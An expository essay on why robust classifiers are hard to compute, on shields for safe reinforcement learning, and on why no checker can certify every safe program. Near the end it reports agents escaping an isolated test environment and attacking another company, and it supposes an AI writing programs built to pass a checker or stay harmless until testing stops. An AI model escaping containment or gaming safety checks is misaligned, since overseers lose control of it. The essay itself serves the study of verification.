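Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn (2018), in *Adversarial examples from computational constraints*, asked why nobody could train a robust image classifier. At the time, the best defence got fewer than half of the CIFAR-10 images right under very small changes, while ordinary networks got over 95% of unaltered images right. They listed four possible explanations, and later that year Bubeck, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators*, added the second one below:

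- No robust classifier exists.
- One exists, but it takes too long to run.
- Finding one requires too many training examples.
- A few examples are enough, but the computation takes too long.
- A fast method exists, and nobody has discovered it yet.

People recognise objects in slightly altered pictures, which suggests that robust classifiers exist for images and run reasonably fast.

Bubeck and colleagues also gave evidence that a lack of examples is not the main problem. Given a finite list of candidate classifiers, a learner can test each one on every permitted change to the training examples and keep the best. The number of examples it needs grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so going from a million candidates to a trillion doubles it. But the number of tests grows in proportion to the number of candidates, so a search through 2^1000 of them would never finish.

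*Adversarially Robust PAC Learning with Optimal VC Rates* (2026) proves that, in the worst case, robust learning needs at most a constant factor more examples than ordinary learning. The gap can be larger for a particular task. Schmidt and colleagues described a task in 2018 for which one example is enough for ordinary learning, but robust learning needs a number that grows at least as fast as the square root of the number of dimensions.

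### A pattern in secret directions

Bubeck and colleagues then constructed a task in which the obstacle is computing time. Each input is a list of d numbers, or a point in d-dimensional space. In almost every direction, points in both categories follow the same normal distribution. The categories differ only in a few secret directions, and simple averages do not reveal the difference.

A small version has one secret direction. Along that direction, points in category A take the value 1 or −1 with equal probability. Points in category B take the value 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each.

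| | Average value | Average square | Average cube | Average fourth power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category A | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Category B | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| Normal distribution | 0 | 1 | 0 | 3 |

A learner that measures only the first three averages cannot distinguish either category from noise. If one category has ten possible values and the other has eleven, the values can be chosen so that both categories match the normal distribution's averages up to the nineteenth power. But anyone who knows the secret direction can easily tell the categories apart. In the small version, every value in one category differs from every value in the other by at least 0.73.

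The full construction blurs the values slightly and uses many secret directions at once. An attacker has to shift a point in most of those directions to disguise its category, so a classifier that checks them all is robust. A learner with time to test every possibility can identify the directions from a number of examples that is only proportional to d.

Finally, Bubeck and colleagues add one more number to each input, 0 for category A and a small constant ρ for category B. An ordinary learner can get every label right by reading this number. But an attacker who can change the input by more than ρ can erase the difference, so a robust learner has to find the secret directions.

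### Learners that see only averages

The proof that this takes too long applies to statistical-query learners. These algorithms query the average of some quantity over a category, such as how often the first number exceeds 0.5, and receive an answer that may be slightly wrong. They never access individual examples. Many standard training methods fit this description, including stochastic gradient descent, the usual way to train neural networks.

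There are exponentially many possible sets of secret directions, all nearly perpendicular to one another, and each query gives useful information about only a tiny fraction of them. Bubeck and colleagues proved that a statistical-query learner therefore needs exponentially many queries, even if the answers are exponentially precise.

A learner that examines individual examples might do better. One such method gives a new input the label of the most similar training example, though Bubeck and colleagues expect it to need exponentially many examples here. Another solves systems of linear equations exactly. The researchers knew of no other kind of fast algorithm that could beat an exponential statistical-query bound, and wrote that finding one for their task would be a "remarkable breakthrough".

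Three years later, Diakonikolas and Kane (2021), in *Non-Gaussian Component Analysis via Lattice Basis Reduction*, found a fast algorithm for a closely related problem. In the simplest case, the data have one secret direction, in which every value is a whole number. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Take d + 1 points. In d dimensions, some multiples of them must add up to zero, and the learner can calculate which.
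2. The same multiples of their secret values must also add up to zero.
3. Use lattice basis reduction, a method for finding small whole-number solutions, to recover the secret values.
4. Solve ordinary linear equations for the direction.

This would work on category A in the small version above, whose secret values are exactly 1 and −1. *SQ Lower Bounds for Non-Gaussian Component Analysis with Weaker Assumptions* (2024) proves that the problem is still exponentially hard for statistical-query learners, so hardness in that model doesn't rule out a fast algorithm of another kind. However, the algorithm works only if the blurring is exponentially small. Bubeck and colleagues blur their values far more, so this attack doesn't work on their task.

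### Hiding the classifier behind a key

If certain cryptographic assumptions hold, there are classifiers that no fast learner can find. In the 2018 construction by Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, the classifier must distinguish random strings of bits from the output of a pseudorandom generator, a program that expands a short random seed into a long string that looks random. Anyone who knows two secret primes can tell the two kinds of string apart, but a fast learner without the primes can do little better than guess.

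Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019), in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, noticed a weakness in this example. The primes help classify unaltered strings, but if an attacker has flipped some bits, the only known classifier tries every combination of flips. A 1,000-bit string has about 166 million combinations of three flips and 2.6 × 10^23 combinations of ten. So a robust classifier exists, but nobody knows whether a fast one can withstand more than a few flips.

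Their own construction avoids this problem:

1. Choose a secret key. It determines a function that assigns 0 or 1 to every string in a way that looks random.
2. To make an example, pick a random string. Attach the function's value for category 0, or the opposite value for category 1.
3. Encode the result with an error-correcting code, which adds enough redundancy to recover it after an attacker has changed up to an eighth of the bits.
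4. Put the category itself at the front as an extra bit.

An ordinary learner reads only the first bit, which an attacker can erase. Someone with the key can still decode the string, recalculate the function's value and compare it with the decoded string. This classifier is fast and robust, but without the key, a learner would have to predict the function on strings outside its training data.

The construction requires only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute and hard to reverse. Nobody has proved that they exist, but most cryptography depends on them. Breaking one cryptographic system, for example with a fast factoring method, would not by itself invalidate the construction, because it could use a different one-way function.

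### Problems that no algorithm can solve

A long enough search would eventually find the secret directions or the key. In *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?*, Colbrook, Antun and Hansen (2021) found problems for which even unlimited time is not enough to compute a neural network that is proved to exist. PNAS published their paper in 2022 under a slightly different title.

Their problems come from image reconstruction. An MRI scanner can work faster if it takes fewer measurements than the image has pixels, but many images then fit the measurements. A standard remedy is to prefer images that a few non-zero numbers can describe. If y is the list of measurements and the matrix A describes the scanner, one version looks for the x that minimises

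λ‖x‖₁ + ‖Ax − y‖₂,

where ‖x‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values in x, ‖Ax − y‖₂ measures how badly x fits the measurements, and λ sets the balance between them. The entries of A may be numbers such as cosines, which a computer can't store exactly. The training algorithm may ask for them to any finite precision, but it never receives the exact values.

For every whole number K from 3 upwards, Colbrook and colleagues constructed a collection of such problems. All of them are well-conditioned by the usual numerical measures, and each has an accurate neural network that solves it. Whether an algorithm can produce that network depends on the accuracy required, as Colbrook, in *Stable and Accurate Neural Networks*, sets out:

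| Accuracy required | Can an algorithm produce the network? |
|---|---|
| K digits (an error of at most 10^−K) | No, and no randomised algorithm can guarantee a better than even chance |
| K − 1 digits | Yes, but there is no limit to how much training data it may need |
| K − 2 digits | Yes, from a single item of training data |

### Why approximate data are not enough

This pattern can also arise in a problem with two unknowns, such as finding the x₁ and x₂ that minimise |x₁| + |x₂| subject to ax₁ + bx₂ = y, where a and b are both extremely close to 1. The sum is smallest when only the unknown with the larger coefficient is nonzero, so the answer is almost exactly (y, 0) if a is larger and (0, y) if b is larger. One of two very simple networks is therefore always right, just as either East or West was safe for the hospital's robot.

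Suppose a and b are both exactly 1, so either network will do. After reading, say, 50 digits of each, the algorithm stops and outputs a network. If a or b alone had been larger by 10^−60, the algorithm could have read the same digits, and it would then have output the same network. But the correct answers in those two cases are about 1.4y apart, so the network must be wrong by about 0.7y or more in one of them. If y is 2 × 10^−K, that error is more than 10^−K, so the algorithm does not guarantee K digits. Even if the algorithm chooses at random, it can't have a better than even chance of being accurate to K digits in both cases.

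We can now add problems in which y is ten times larger and a and b are never equal. An algorithm can achieve K − 1 digits on these by reading a and b until they differ, but nobody can say in advance how long this will take. For the problems with the smaller y, it can answer (0, 0), which is accurate enough. To achieve K − 2 digits, it can answer (0, 0) for every problem.

A faster computer wouldn't help, because the algorithm lacks information rather than time. In the University of Cambridge's account of the work, *Mathematical paradox demonstrates the limits of AI*, Antun says that "you can never get the perfect information". The theorem holds even for an imaginary machine that can solve the halting problem, which means deciding whether any given program will ever stop, something no real computer can do.

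Colbrook and colleagues also tested two kinds of network on problems with 19 measurements and 20 unknowns. They trained LISTA networks on 8,000 examples and used an algorithm to construct FIRENETs. The table shows how far the networks' outputs were from the correct solution.

| Accuracy that the theorem rules out | LISTA, data accurate to 2^−10 | LISTA, data accurate to 2^−30 | FIRENET, data accurate to 2^−10 | FIRENET, data accurate to 2^−30 |
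|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.29997 | 0.30000 | 0.25978 | 0.25981 |
| 0.001 | 0.0030 | 0.0030 | 0.0026 | 0.0026 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0000030 | 0.0000030 | 0.0000015 | 0.0000015 |

Making the data about a million times more precise did not reduce the errors.

The theorem requires the network's output to be close to the best solution, which is stricter than requiring its value under the formula to be close to the best value. In the two-variable problem, (y, 0) and (0, y) have almost the same value, and ordinary methods easily find one of them. Either would be acceptable for some purposes, but in a medical scan they might be two different images, only one of which shows what is in the patient.

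### When an algorithm can build a stable network

If two very different images produce almost the same measurements, a method that reconstructs both accurately must be unstable, because a tiny change in the measurements changes its output from one image to the other. Stability alone is easy to achieve. A network that always outputs a blank image is stable, just as a robot that never leaves its charging bay is safe.

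The positive result in *Can stable and accurate neural networks be computed?* therefore assumes that the measurements have a robust null space property. Roughly, this prevents different images from producing almost the same measurements if each image can be described with few non-zero numbers. For MRI, a suitable random choice of measurements has this property with high probability.

Under this assumption, an algorithm can construct a FIRENET whose error is at most a constant times

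δ + e^(−n).

δ covers the noise and how far the image departs from a simple description. The number of layers is proportional to n, and adding ten to n makes the second term about 22,000 times smaller. The algorithm converts the steps of a standard optimisation method into network layers, so the guarantee doesn't depend on training going well.

Colbrook and colleagues searched for changes that would fool a FIRENET, and its errors stayed about as small as the changes. The same kind of attack completely distorted the images from AUTOMAP, an earlier network for MRI. Training another network on noisy pictures of ellipses made it stable, but it almost erased a small detail of a kind that was not in its training data, an error that could cause a doctor to miss a tumour.

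Later work extended the approach to other problems in which a nearly optimal objective value guarantees a nearly correct answer. Colbrook's examples include filling in the missing entries of a table. A 2025 paper he wrote with Adcock and Neyra-Nesterenko gives a method that doesn't require the problem's constants in advance.

### Slow and impossible

The two kinds of result have different consequences for someone who hopes that better AI or faster computers will find the network.

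| | Secret directions or keys | Reconstruction to K digits |
|---|---|---|
| What the learner lacks | Time | Exact data |
| Would an exhaustive search work? | Yes | No |
| What the hardness proof assumes | The learner sees only averages, or one-way functions exist | The data are only ever approximate |
| What could help | A new kind of algorithm, if the assumption fails | Lower accuracy, exact data or an easier class of problems |

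The secret directions and keys resemble the hard families of games related to Hex, where a method for finding the winning move exists but nobody knows a fast one. New discoveries can overturn the belief that a problem has no fast method, as the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis showed in October 2026, but the theorem of Colbrook and colleagues could be overturned only if its proof contains a mistake.

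*Computability of Optimizers* (2023) proves that, for a certain small network, no algorithm can always compute the weights that minimise the training error. Training might still find a network that works well, because very different weights can produce almost the same behaviour.

Fixing a network's size in advance can also prevent training from finding a network that is known to exist. *The mathematics of adversarial attacks in AI* (2021) proves that, for many simple classification problems, training a network with a fixed layout produces one that is either inaccurate or unstable, even though networks that are both accurate and stable exist.

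### Whether natural tasks are like this

Nobody has shown that recognising doors or faces involves secret directions or keys, and Degwekar and colleagues give a reason to doubt it. They proved that any task with a fast robust classifier that is hard to learn, in their sense, can be used to build a one-way function. Under some further conditions, such a task can also be used to build a weak form of public-key encryption, which lets strangers communicate privately without first sharing a key. They would be very surprised if ordinary image recognition provided this, so they suspect that fast learning methods for natural tasks exist but have not yet been discovered.

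However, this definition of "hard to learn" is strict, because it requires a single fast attacker whose altered inputs reduce every fast learner to guessing. An image task could be hard in a weaker but still troublesome way, for instance if each learner had a different weakness.

Recent theorems give some support to the optimistic view. *Robust learning of halfspaces under log-concave marginals* (2025) gives a robust method for categories separated by a single flat boundary, and it is about as fast as the best ordinary method. In *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026) extended this to far more complicated boundaries for data that follow a normal distribution. They assume that some good classifier has few inputs near its boundary, meaning that for any distance r, the probability that an input lies within r of the boundary is at most a fixed constant times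 r.

Ordinary methods can find an accurate classifier in this setting, but its boundary may wind through the data so that small changes to the inputs flip many labels. To prevent this, Lange and colleagues add a variable for distance and fit a function meant to give the highest and lowest values within that distance of each input. The training data don't include these values, so the algorithm instead requires that moving the input a short way not change the function faster than increasing the distance does.

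The running time is roughly d^(K²/ε²) if the classifier may make a fraction ε more errors than the best one with such a boundary, and Kr is no larger than about ε. This nearly matches the known lower limit for ordinary statistical-query learning. But with K = 1, ε = 0.1 and the 3,072 numbers of a CIFAR-10 image, the formula gives about 10^349 steps, even before including the factors it omits. Real images also don't follow a normal distribution. The points in Bubeck and colleagues' task don't quite follow one, so the two results don't contradict each other.

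In practice, developers often use adversarial training, in which they attack the network during training and teach it to give the right answer anyway. This protects the network only against attacks like those used in training. Another defence, randomised smoothing, takes the network's most common answer across many noisy copies of the input, but the noise can also blur real differences between categories. Lange and colleagues write that robustness for modern large-scale systems "remains far from reach".

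We can't tell from that failure whether the task is inherently slow or researchers haven't found the right method. To prove that robust image recognition is hard, somebody would need a mathematical description of natural images, and Bubeck and colleagues pointed out that researchers don't agree on one. For MRI, the random choice of measurements provides enough structure to prove that an algorithm works, but nobody has identified a comparable property of photographs.

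## Shields: safe policies computed from a known model

When people can list every situation a system may face and everything that may follow each action, proving that a safe policy exists also produces the policy. The proof is an algorithm that crosses out every situation from which an accident can't be ruled out. Engineers can turn the result into a shield, a program that blocks a learned system's actions when they could lead to an accident.

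### Safety games

A safety game has a finite set of states, some of them forbidden. In each turn the agent picks an action, the environment picks a response, and together these determine the next state. The agent wins if play never enters a forbidden state. The environment might be the wind or another vehicle, and the game treats it as an opponent so that the safety guarantee covers every response it could make.

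Backward induction works from the end of a game, but a safety game may have no end. The algorithm therefore starts with all the permitted states and shrinks the set:

1. Let W be the set of all states that are not forbidden.
2. Remove from W every state in which no action keeps the agent inside W whatever the environment does.
3. Repeat step 2 until it removes nothing.

If next(s, a, e) is the state that follows action a and response e in state s, each round replaces W with

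{s in W : ∃a ∀e next(s, a, e) is in W}.

### A hospital floor with nine cells

Suppose the hospital's delivery robot works on this floor:

| | West | Middle | East |
|---|---|---|---|
| **North** | 1 | 2 | 3 (scanner room) |
| **Centre** | 4 (start) | 5 | 6 (scanner room) |
| **South** | 7 | 8 | 9 (ward) |

The robot can wait or move one cell north, south or east. It can't go west because the floor slopes down to the east. A wall separates cell 1 from cell 4. After each action, the slope may carry the robot one more cell east. Cells 3 and 6 are forbidden.

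| Round | W at the start | Removed | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1, 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 2 | Waiting or going east can end in cell 3, and going south can end in cell 6 |
| 2 | 1, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 1 | Waiting or going east can end in cell 2 |
| 3 | 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 | None | Every cell has an action that stays in W |

A robot in cell 1 is in no immediate danger, but it can't stop the slope from carrying it to cell 2 and then into the scanner room. Cell 5 is next to the scanner room but is safe, because going south leads to cell 8 or 9.

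The final set also gives the policy. In each cell, the robot may take any action that is certain to keep it in W.

| Cell | Allowed | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Wait, south | East |
| 5 | South | Wait, north, east |
| 7 | Wait, north, east | None |
| 8 | Wait, east | North |
| 9 | Wait | North |

These rules let the robot wait in cell 4 forever, which is safe but delivers nothing. Adding a deadline prevents this. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem et al., 2025) explains that "reach the target within 30 minutes" is a safety property, because a violation shows up after a finite time. If the parcel must arrive within three moves, a state consists of a cell and the number of moves left, which makes 36 states. The robot's only allowed first move is then south, and if it goes east from there, it reaches the ward in time whatever happens on the slope.

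### Why the algorithm is correct

Every round except the last removes at least one state. With seven permitted cells, the algorithm must stop within eight rounds.

When the computation stops, every state left in W has an action that keeps the agent in W. An agent that starts in W can therefore avoid forbidden states forever by taking such an action every turn.

The algorithm also never removes a state from which the agent could stay safe. In a state removed in the first round, the environment can respond to every action by moving to a forbidden state. In a state removed in the second round, it can respond to every action by moving to a forbidden state or to one removed in the first round. So from a state removed in round k, the environment can force an accident within k turns. Remembering more or choosing at random would not help the agent, because the environment responds after the agent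 has acted.

If the algorithm removes the starting state, no safe policy exists from there, and if W ends up empty, none exists from anywhere. Suppose the whole east column were the scanner room. The first round would remove cells 2, 5 and 8, and the second would remove 1, 4 and 7. Training could not then make the robot safe on this floor, so the hospital would have to change the floor, the robot or the requirement.

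### Putting a shield around a learned system

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied safety games to systems that learn from reward. The shield can give the learner a list of safe actions to choose from, or it can let the learner choose freely and replace any unsafe choice. Both methods work without anyone understanding the learner's neural network. The shield restricts the learner only when an action could let the environment force a violation. A shield that replaces actions has to stay on after training, because the network may never have learned to avoid unsafe actions.

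One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. Up to 2 litres a second flow in when the valve is open, and up to 1 litre a second flows out. Once the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for at least three seconds. The game has 602 states. The resulting shield prevents the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, because the valve would have to stay open for three seconds, which could add 6 litres.

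On a 9×9 grid with walls and bombs, computing the shield took 2 seconds, and only robots without a shield received negative rewards. Alshiekh and colleagues also shielded a network that played the video game Seaquest from screen images. Its score stayed about the same, and it no longer broke the rules about when to surface. But the shield read the submarine's depth and oxygen directly from the simulator, whereas a robot in a hospital has to rely on sensors.

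Könighofer and colleagues trained a delivery drone in a grid world with a second drone. The shield's model assumed the second drone was trying to hit the first. The shielded delivery drone never collided and learned in a fraction of the time it took without a shield. The unshielded drone eventually earned a similar reward, but only after many collisions. In *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026), an unshielded agent never learned to avoid a patrolling opponent and kept getting caught throughout training. The shielded agent soon learned to reach its goal and consistently avoided the opponent.

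### Allowing a small risk

A shield that rules out every accident can be too strict. In another of the drone experiments, the wind had a 5% chance of blowing the drone off course in each cell. A shield that allowed no risk sent the drone on a long detour and lowered its final reward. Shields that allowed a 3% or 5% risk over the next 20 steps let it fly between the buildings. It then learned faster and earned more reward than with the strict shield or with none, though it had more accidents than with the strict shield.

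Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018) developed shields for probabilistic models in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*. A common design allows an action if the agent could still keep the risk low by behaving as safely as possible afterwards. This doesn't limit the total risk, because the agent may not behave that way. Könighofer and colleagues give an example with four steps, in which the total risk must not exceed 10%. At each step, action A is safe and action B has a 10% chance of causing an accident. The shield allows B every time, because the agent could choose A from then on. An agent that always chooses B has an accident with probability 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34%.

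A shield can prevent this by keeping a risk budget. *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) describes a shield that gives the agent a total budget and requires it to specify how much to reserve for each possible next state. In the example, the first B uses up the whole 10%, so the shield allows only A afterwards.

Without such declarations, no shield can be both safe and fully permissive. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Macák et al., 2026) proves this for every risk limit strictly between 0 and 1. Suppose a lift takes the robot to the left or right corridor with equal probability, each corridor has a turning that leads to the scanner room, and the limit is 50%. A policy that takes that turning in only one corridor is within the limit. But the shield has information only about what the robot does in the corridor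 it reaches, not what it would have done in the other. The risk can reach 100% if the shield allows both turnings, but if it blocks either one, it interferes with a policy that was within the limit.

Heck and colleagues therefore look for "saturated" shields, which are safe but would become unsafe if they allowed any further policy. They prove that one always exists, but in general the proof uses the axiom of choice, a principle that lets mathematicians make infinitely many choices without a rule for making them, so it provides no algorithm for finding one. This matters less than it does in Hex, because Heck and colleagues can compute safe shields that are stricter than necessary. They can also relax such a shield one permission at a time, keeping each change only if the shield remains safe.

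### The number of states

The basic algorithm takes time proportional to the size of the game, but each yes-or-no fact about the environment doubles the number of states. Thirty doors that can each be open or shut have about 1.07 billion combinations, and sixty have about 1.2 × 10^18. Könighofer and colleagues report that the best methods can handle billions of states. Designers can reduce the number of states by leaving out anything that doesn't affect safety, such as the drone's destination. Pranger and Könighofer note that their own software lists every state, which restricts it to small models.

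Rules about how quickly something may change make a shield even harder to compute, because it has to track recent states. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety* (2026), the running time grows as |S|^(k+1) × |A|, where |S| is the number of states, |A| the number of actions and k the number of recent states that matter. With 1,000 states and four actions, going from k = 1 to k = 2 raises this product from 4 million to 4 billion.

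Finding a safe policy is harder when a robot sees only part of its surroundings. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding for POMDPs* notes that finding a policy that reaches a goal while avoiding forbidden states is then EXPTIME-complete, so the worst cases need exponential time. Unlike the hardness of finding a winning move in Hex-like games, this doesn't depend on an unproved assumption. Solvers often do much better in practice.

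Positions and speeds that vary continuously have infinitely many values. *Uppaal Coshy* (2025) describes a tool that divides the space of these values into cells and tests a finite number of points in each. For the general systems it handles, no algorithm can always decide exactly which states are reachable, so the shield is approximate. The tool could miss an unsafe point between the ones it tests.

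### When the model is wrong or unknown

A shield's guarantee holds only if the model includes everything the environment can do. On the hospital floor, the shield lets the robot wait in cell 4. If somebody waxes the floor so that the slope can carry the robot two cells, waiting there can end in the scanner room. Alshiekh and colleagues make this limit explicit in their construction, which counts the game as won as soon as the environment does something the model excludes.

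Designers can measure the environment, but the measurements are uncertain. If a robot tries an action 10 times without an accident, a simple 95% upper confidence bound on the risk is still about 26%. After 20,000 such tries, it is about 0.015%. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues build their shield for the worst probabilities consistent with the data, using between 10 and 20,000 samples for each action in each state. Every policy the shield allows then meets the required level of safety, with an overall confidence of 95%.

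The experiments used two versions each of three small environments, including a form of Pacman. The cautious shields met the safety requirement in all of them, but reduced the reward when data were scarce. With too few samples, the method sometimes could not produce a shield. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned more reward but failed the requirement. Each test used only 15 episodes, repeated with three random seeds, so the assurance of safety comes mainly from the theorem.

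Gathering the data can itself be dangerous. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that updates the shield while the agent learns. The method assumes that designers know which states can follow each action, but not how likely each state is. If an action's estimated risk is between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a cautious shield blocks the action and an optimistic one allows it. Too much caution can prevent the agent from collecting the data that would show the action is safe.

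Other methods do without a complete model and train a second network, called a critic, to estimate the risk. The formal guarantees of *ProSh* (2025) depend on the critic's accuracy, and its theory covers only deterministic environments. Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding*, train a critic to predict whether a whole sequence of actions will finish safely. In a simulated city, this made training considerably safer than checking one step at a time, with no loss in task performance. But safety then depends on whether training produced a good critic, an uncertainty that a computed shield avoids.

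### Language-model agents on the open internet

A language-model agent that browses websites, sends emails and runs code has no list of states like the nine cells. Its environment includes other people's software and strangers' replies, both of which change without notice. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026), a position paper, argues that shielding needs knowledge of how actions affect safety, "an assumption LLM agent environments structurally violate".

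Treating everything unknown as an opponent doesn't help much. If any website might respond harmfully to any message, the algorithm removes nearly every state in which the agent can still send messages, and the remaining policy is to stay offline.

The forbidden states are also hard to define. A program can check whether a robot's coordinates lie inside the scanner room, but whether an email misleads its reader depends on what the reader already knows. Designers can still write rules for things a computer can recognise, such as deleting files or making a payment. The position paper cites AgentSpec, a language for writing such rules, which prevented unsafe actions in over 90% of tests with agents that write code. That success rate was measured in tests, whereas a shield computed from a correct model covers every case. An agent that can run code it has just written is also hard to shield, because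 the shield would have to predict what an arbitrary program will do.

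## Safe programs that no checker can approve

An AI agent that writes code may produce a safe program that nobody can recognise as safe. No method can predict what every program will do, even with the program's full text and unlimited time. Any checker that approves only safe programs must therefore fail to approve some safe ones. How much this matters depends on whether people need to know if every program is safe or only need a supply of programs they can trust.

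### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem. A modern version of the proof has three steps:

1. Suppose a program D always answers correctly whether a given program will halt.
2. Write a program G that runs D on G's own text and then does the opposite. If D answers "halts", G loops forever. If D answers "runs forever", G stops.
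3. Either answer is wrong about G, so D cannot exist.

(A theorem of Stephen Kleene's guarantees that a program can obtain its own text.)

Suppose an AI assistant writes programs for the hospital's delivery robot. One program keeps the robot parked while running some calculation M, and drives the robot into the scanner room if M halts. This program is safe exactly when M runs forever, so a checker that gave a correct verdict on every program would solve the halting problem. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) takes this construction from earlier work by Alfonseca and colleagues on containing a superintelligence.

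Henry Rice extended the result in 1953 to every property of what a program computes, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the standard proof. Take a program q that has the property, and suppose that a program with no output lacks it. For any M, write a program that runs M and, if M halts, behaves like q. The new program has the property exactly when M halts. (If the program with no output has the property, start with a q that lacks it.) Rice's theorem doesn't cover facts about a program's text, such as whether it has fewer than 100 lines.

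### A program that asks about itself

A checker doesn't have to give a verdict on everything. It could approve a program when it finds a certificate, such as a proof of safety, and otherwise keep looking. Pérez-Acle proves that if such a checker never approves an unsafe program, it still misses some safe ones. Call the checker C, and let Q be a program with these instructions:

- Keep the robot parked and search for a certificate that makes C approve Q.
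- If the search finds one, drive into the scanner room.

If C could approve Q, the search would eventually find the certificate and the robot would drive into the scanner room. C would then have approved an unsafe program, which it never does. So there is no such certificate, the robot stays parked forever, and Q is a safe program that C cannot approve.

Q needs little code beyond that of the checker it defeats. Pérez-Acle built Q for four simple checkers between 64 and 409 characters long, and each version was fewer than 950 characters longer than its checker.

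Anyone who trusts C can follow this argument and conclude that Q is safe. They could then write a second checker that approves everything C approves, plus Q, but it would miss a similar program. Every checker misses at least one safe program. Still, each safe program can be approved by some reliable checker, because a checker that approves only that program never approves an unsafe one. But to know that this checker is reliable, somebody must already know that the program is safe.

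### A search for a contradiction

Mathematicians can derive most of their theorems from a standard set of axioms called ZFC. Suppose the hospital's checker approves a program only when it finds a proof in ZFC that the program is safe. The AI assistant submits a program that lists every theorem of ZFC, one after another, and drives the robot into the scanner room if it ever reaches 0 = 1.

If ZFC is consistent, meaning free of contradictions, the program never reaches 0 = 1 and is safe. But a proof in ZFC that the program is safe would also prove that ZFC is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove its own consistency, so the checker cannot approve the program. If ZFC is inconsistent, it proves every statement, including the false one that this program is safe.

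*A Relatively Small Turing Machine Whose Behavior Is Independent of Set Theory* (Yedidia and Aaronson, 2016) gives a complete machine that ZFC cannot prove runs forever, assuming ZFC is consistent. The machine has 7,910 states, and its description takes about 20 kilobytes. It tests a statement about graphs that implies the consistency of ZFC, which takes less space than listing theorems.

The hospital could add "ZFC is consistent" to the checker's axioms. The checker could then approve the assistant's program, but not one that looks for a contradiction in the enlarged set of axioms.

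Ordinary mathematics provides less exotic cases. Pérez-Acle describes a program that checks each even number from 4 upwards and does harm if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly when Goldbach's conjecture is true, which was still an open question when he wrote in November 2026. He tested it for up to a million steps and found nothing wrong. No checker could approve a similar program that looked for a counterexample to Fermat's Last Theorem until Andrew Wiles proved the theorem in the 1990s.

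### What a finite record can settle

In Pérez-Acle's main theorem, programs are deterministic and can use unlimited time and memory. A program is safe if it never performs one designated operation when run on a fixed input. He also considers a confidentiality rule, under which a program must publish the same output whichever of two secrets it receives, and a rule that a program must eventually answer every request. For each rule, he asks whether some procedure could eventually confirm every program that follows it without confirming one that breaks it.

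| Rule | Can a procedure confirm every violation? | Can a procedure confirm every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform the forbidden operation | Yes | No |
| Publish the same output for both secrets | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged on the first T steps only | Yes | Yes, but it can take about T steps |

An observer who sees the robot enter the scanner room has proof of a violation, but a thousand hours without one don't prove that the robot will stay out during the next hour. Confidentiality is harder to check because an observer who sees a program publish less in one run than in another can't tell whether it is leaking the secret or is just slow.

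*Safety Is $\Pi_1$, Provability Is $\Sigma_1$* (Kang and Kim, 2026) applies the same asymmetry to a real breach. In July 2026, OpenAI ran agents in an isolated test environment that it had tested and validated. The agents got out by chaining several unknown vulnerabilities, and about 700 of them attacked the AI company Hugging Face. One working exploit is enough to prove that a system is unsafe, but passing any number of tests doesn't prove that it is safe. Kang and Kim also show that using a better AI to propose exploits doesn't remove this limit. The better AI finds more exploits within a given budget, but an exploit may still exist when it finds none.

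Pérez-Acle characterises the rules that evidence can confirm. A finite record of what the program visibly did must be enough to prove compliance, and a computer must be able to list the records that prove it. "Publish a signed log before the first delivery" is such a rule, because once the robot has complied, nothing it does later can change that.

A time limit makes all three rules decidable, since the checker can run the program until the limit. But a checker that is always right cannot always finish well before the limit, because a program can run the checker on itself and then do whatever makes the verdict wrong. Limiting memory helps just as little in the worst case. A program with 100 bits of memory has about 10^30 possible states, and for some programs of roughly this size, a checker that is always right would need a comparable number of steps.

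Rice's theorem already implied that no checker can decide these questions for every program. Pérez-Acle adds the difference between confirming violations and confirming compliance, the size of the programs a checker misses, and the drawback of a time limit. He describes the underlying methods as classical.

He also tested 2.2 million random programs, of which only 1.6% were unsafe. Among the longest programs, which had 24 instructions, an 8-step test missed 30% of the unsafe ones. A 128-step test missed no unsafe programs of any length. Difficult cases seem to be rare among random programs, but this is limited reassurance about programs from a capable AI trying to pass the test, because it can write a program that does nothing unsafe until step 129.

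### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita defines an alignment property as any set that contains some, but not all, of the functions that programs can compute. For a fixed system, his result is Rice's theorem. His main addition concerns a system that replaces itself with a new version according to a computable rule. He proves that, under certain conditions, no algorithm can always tell whether a program and its next version are either both safe or both unsafe.

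As he points out, this is Rice's theorem again, because "the next version has the same safety status" is itself a property of what the program computes. The theorem assumes that a program that does nothing is unsafe. That is true under a rule such as "always answer" but not under "never enter the scanner room", which an idle program obeys. The proof also works if the idle program is safe and stays safe, so the theorem can easily be extended to cover the second kind of rule.

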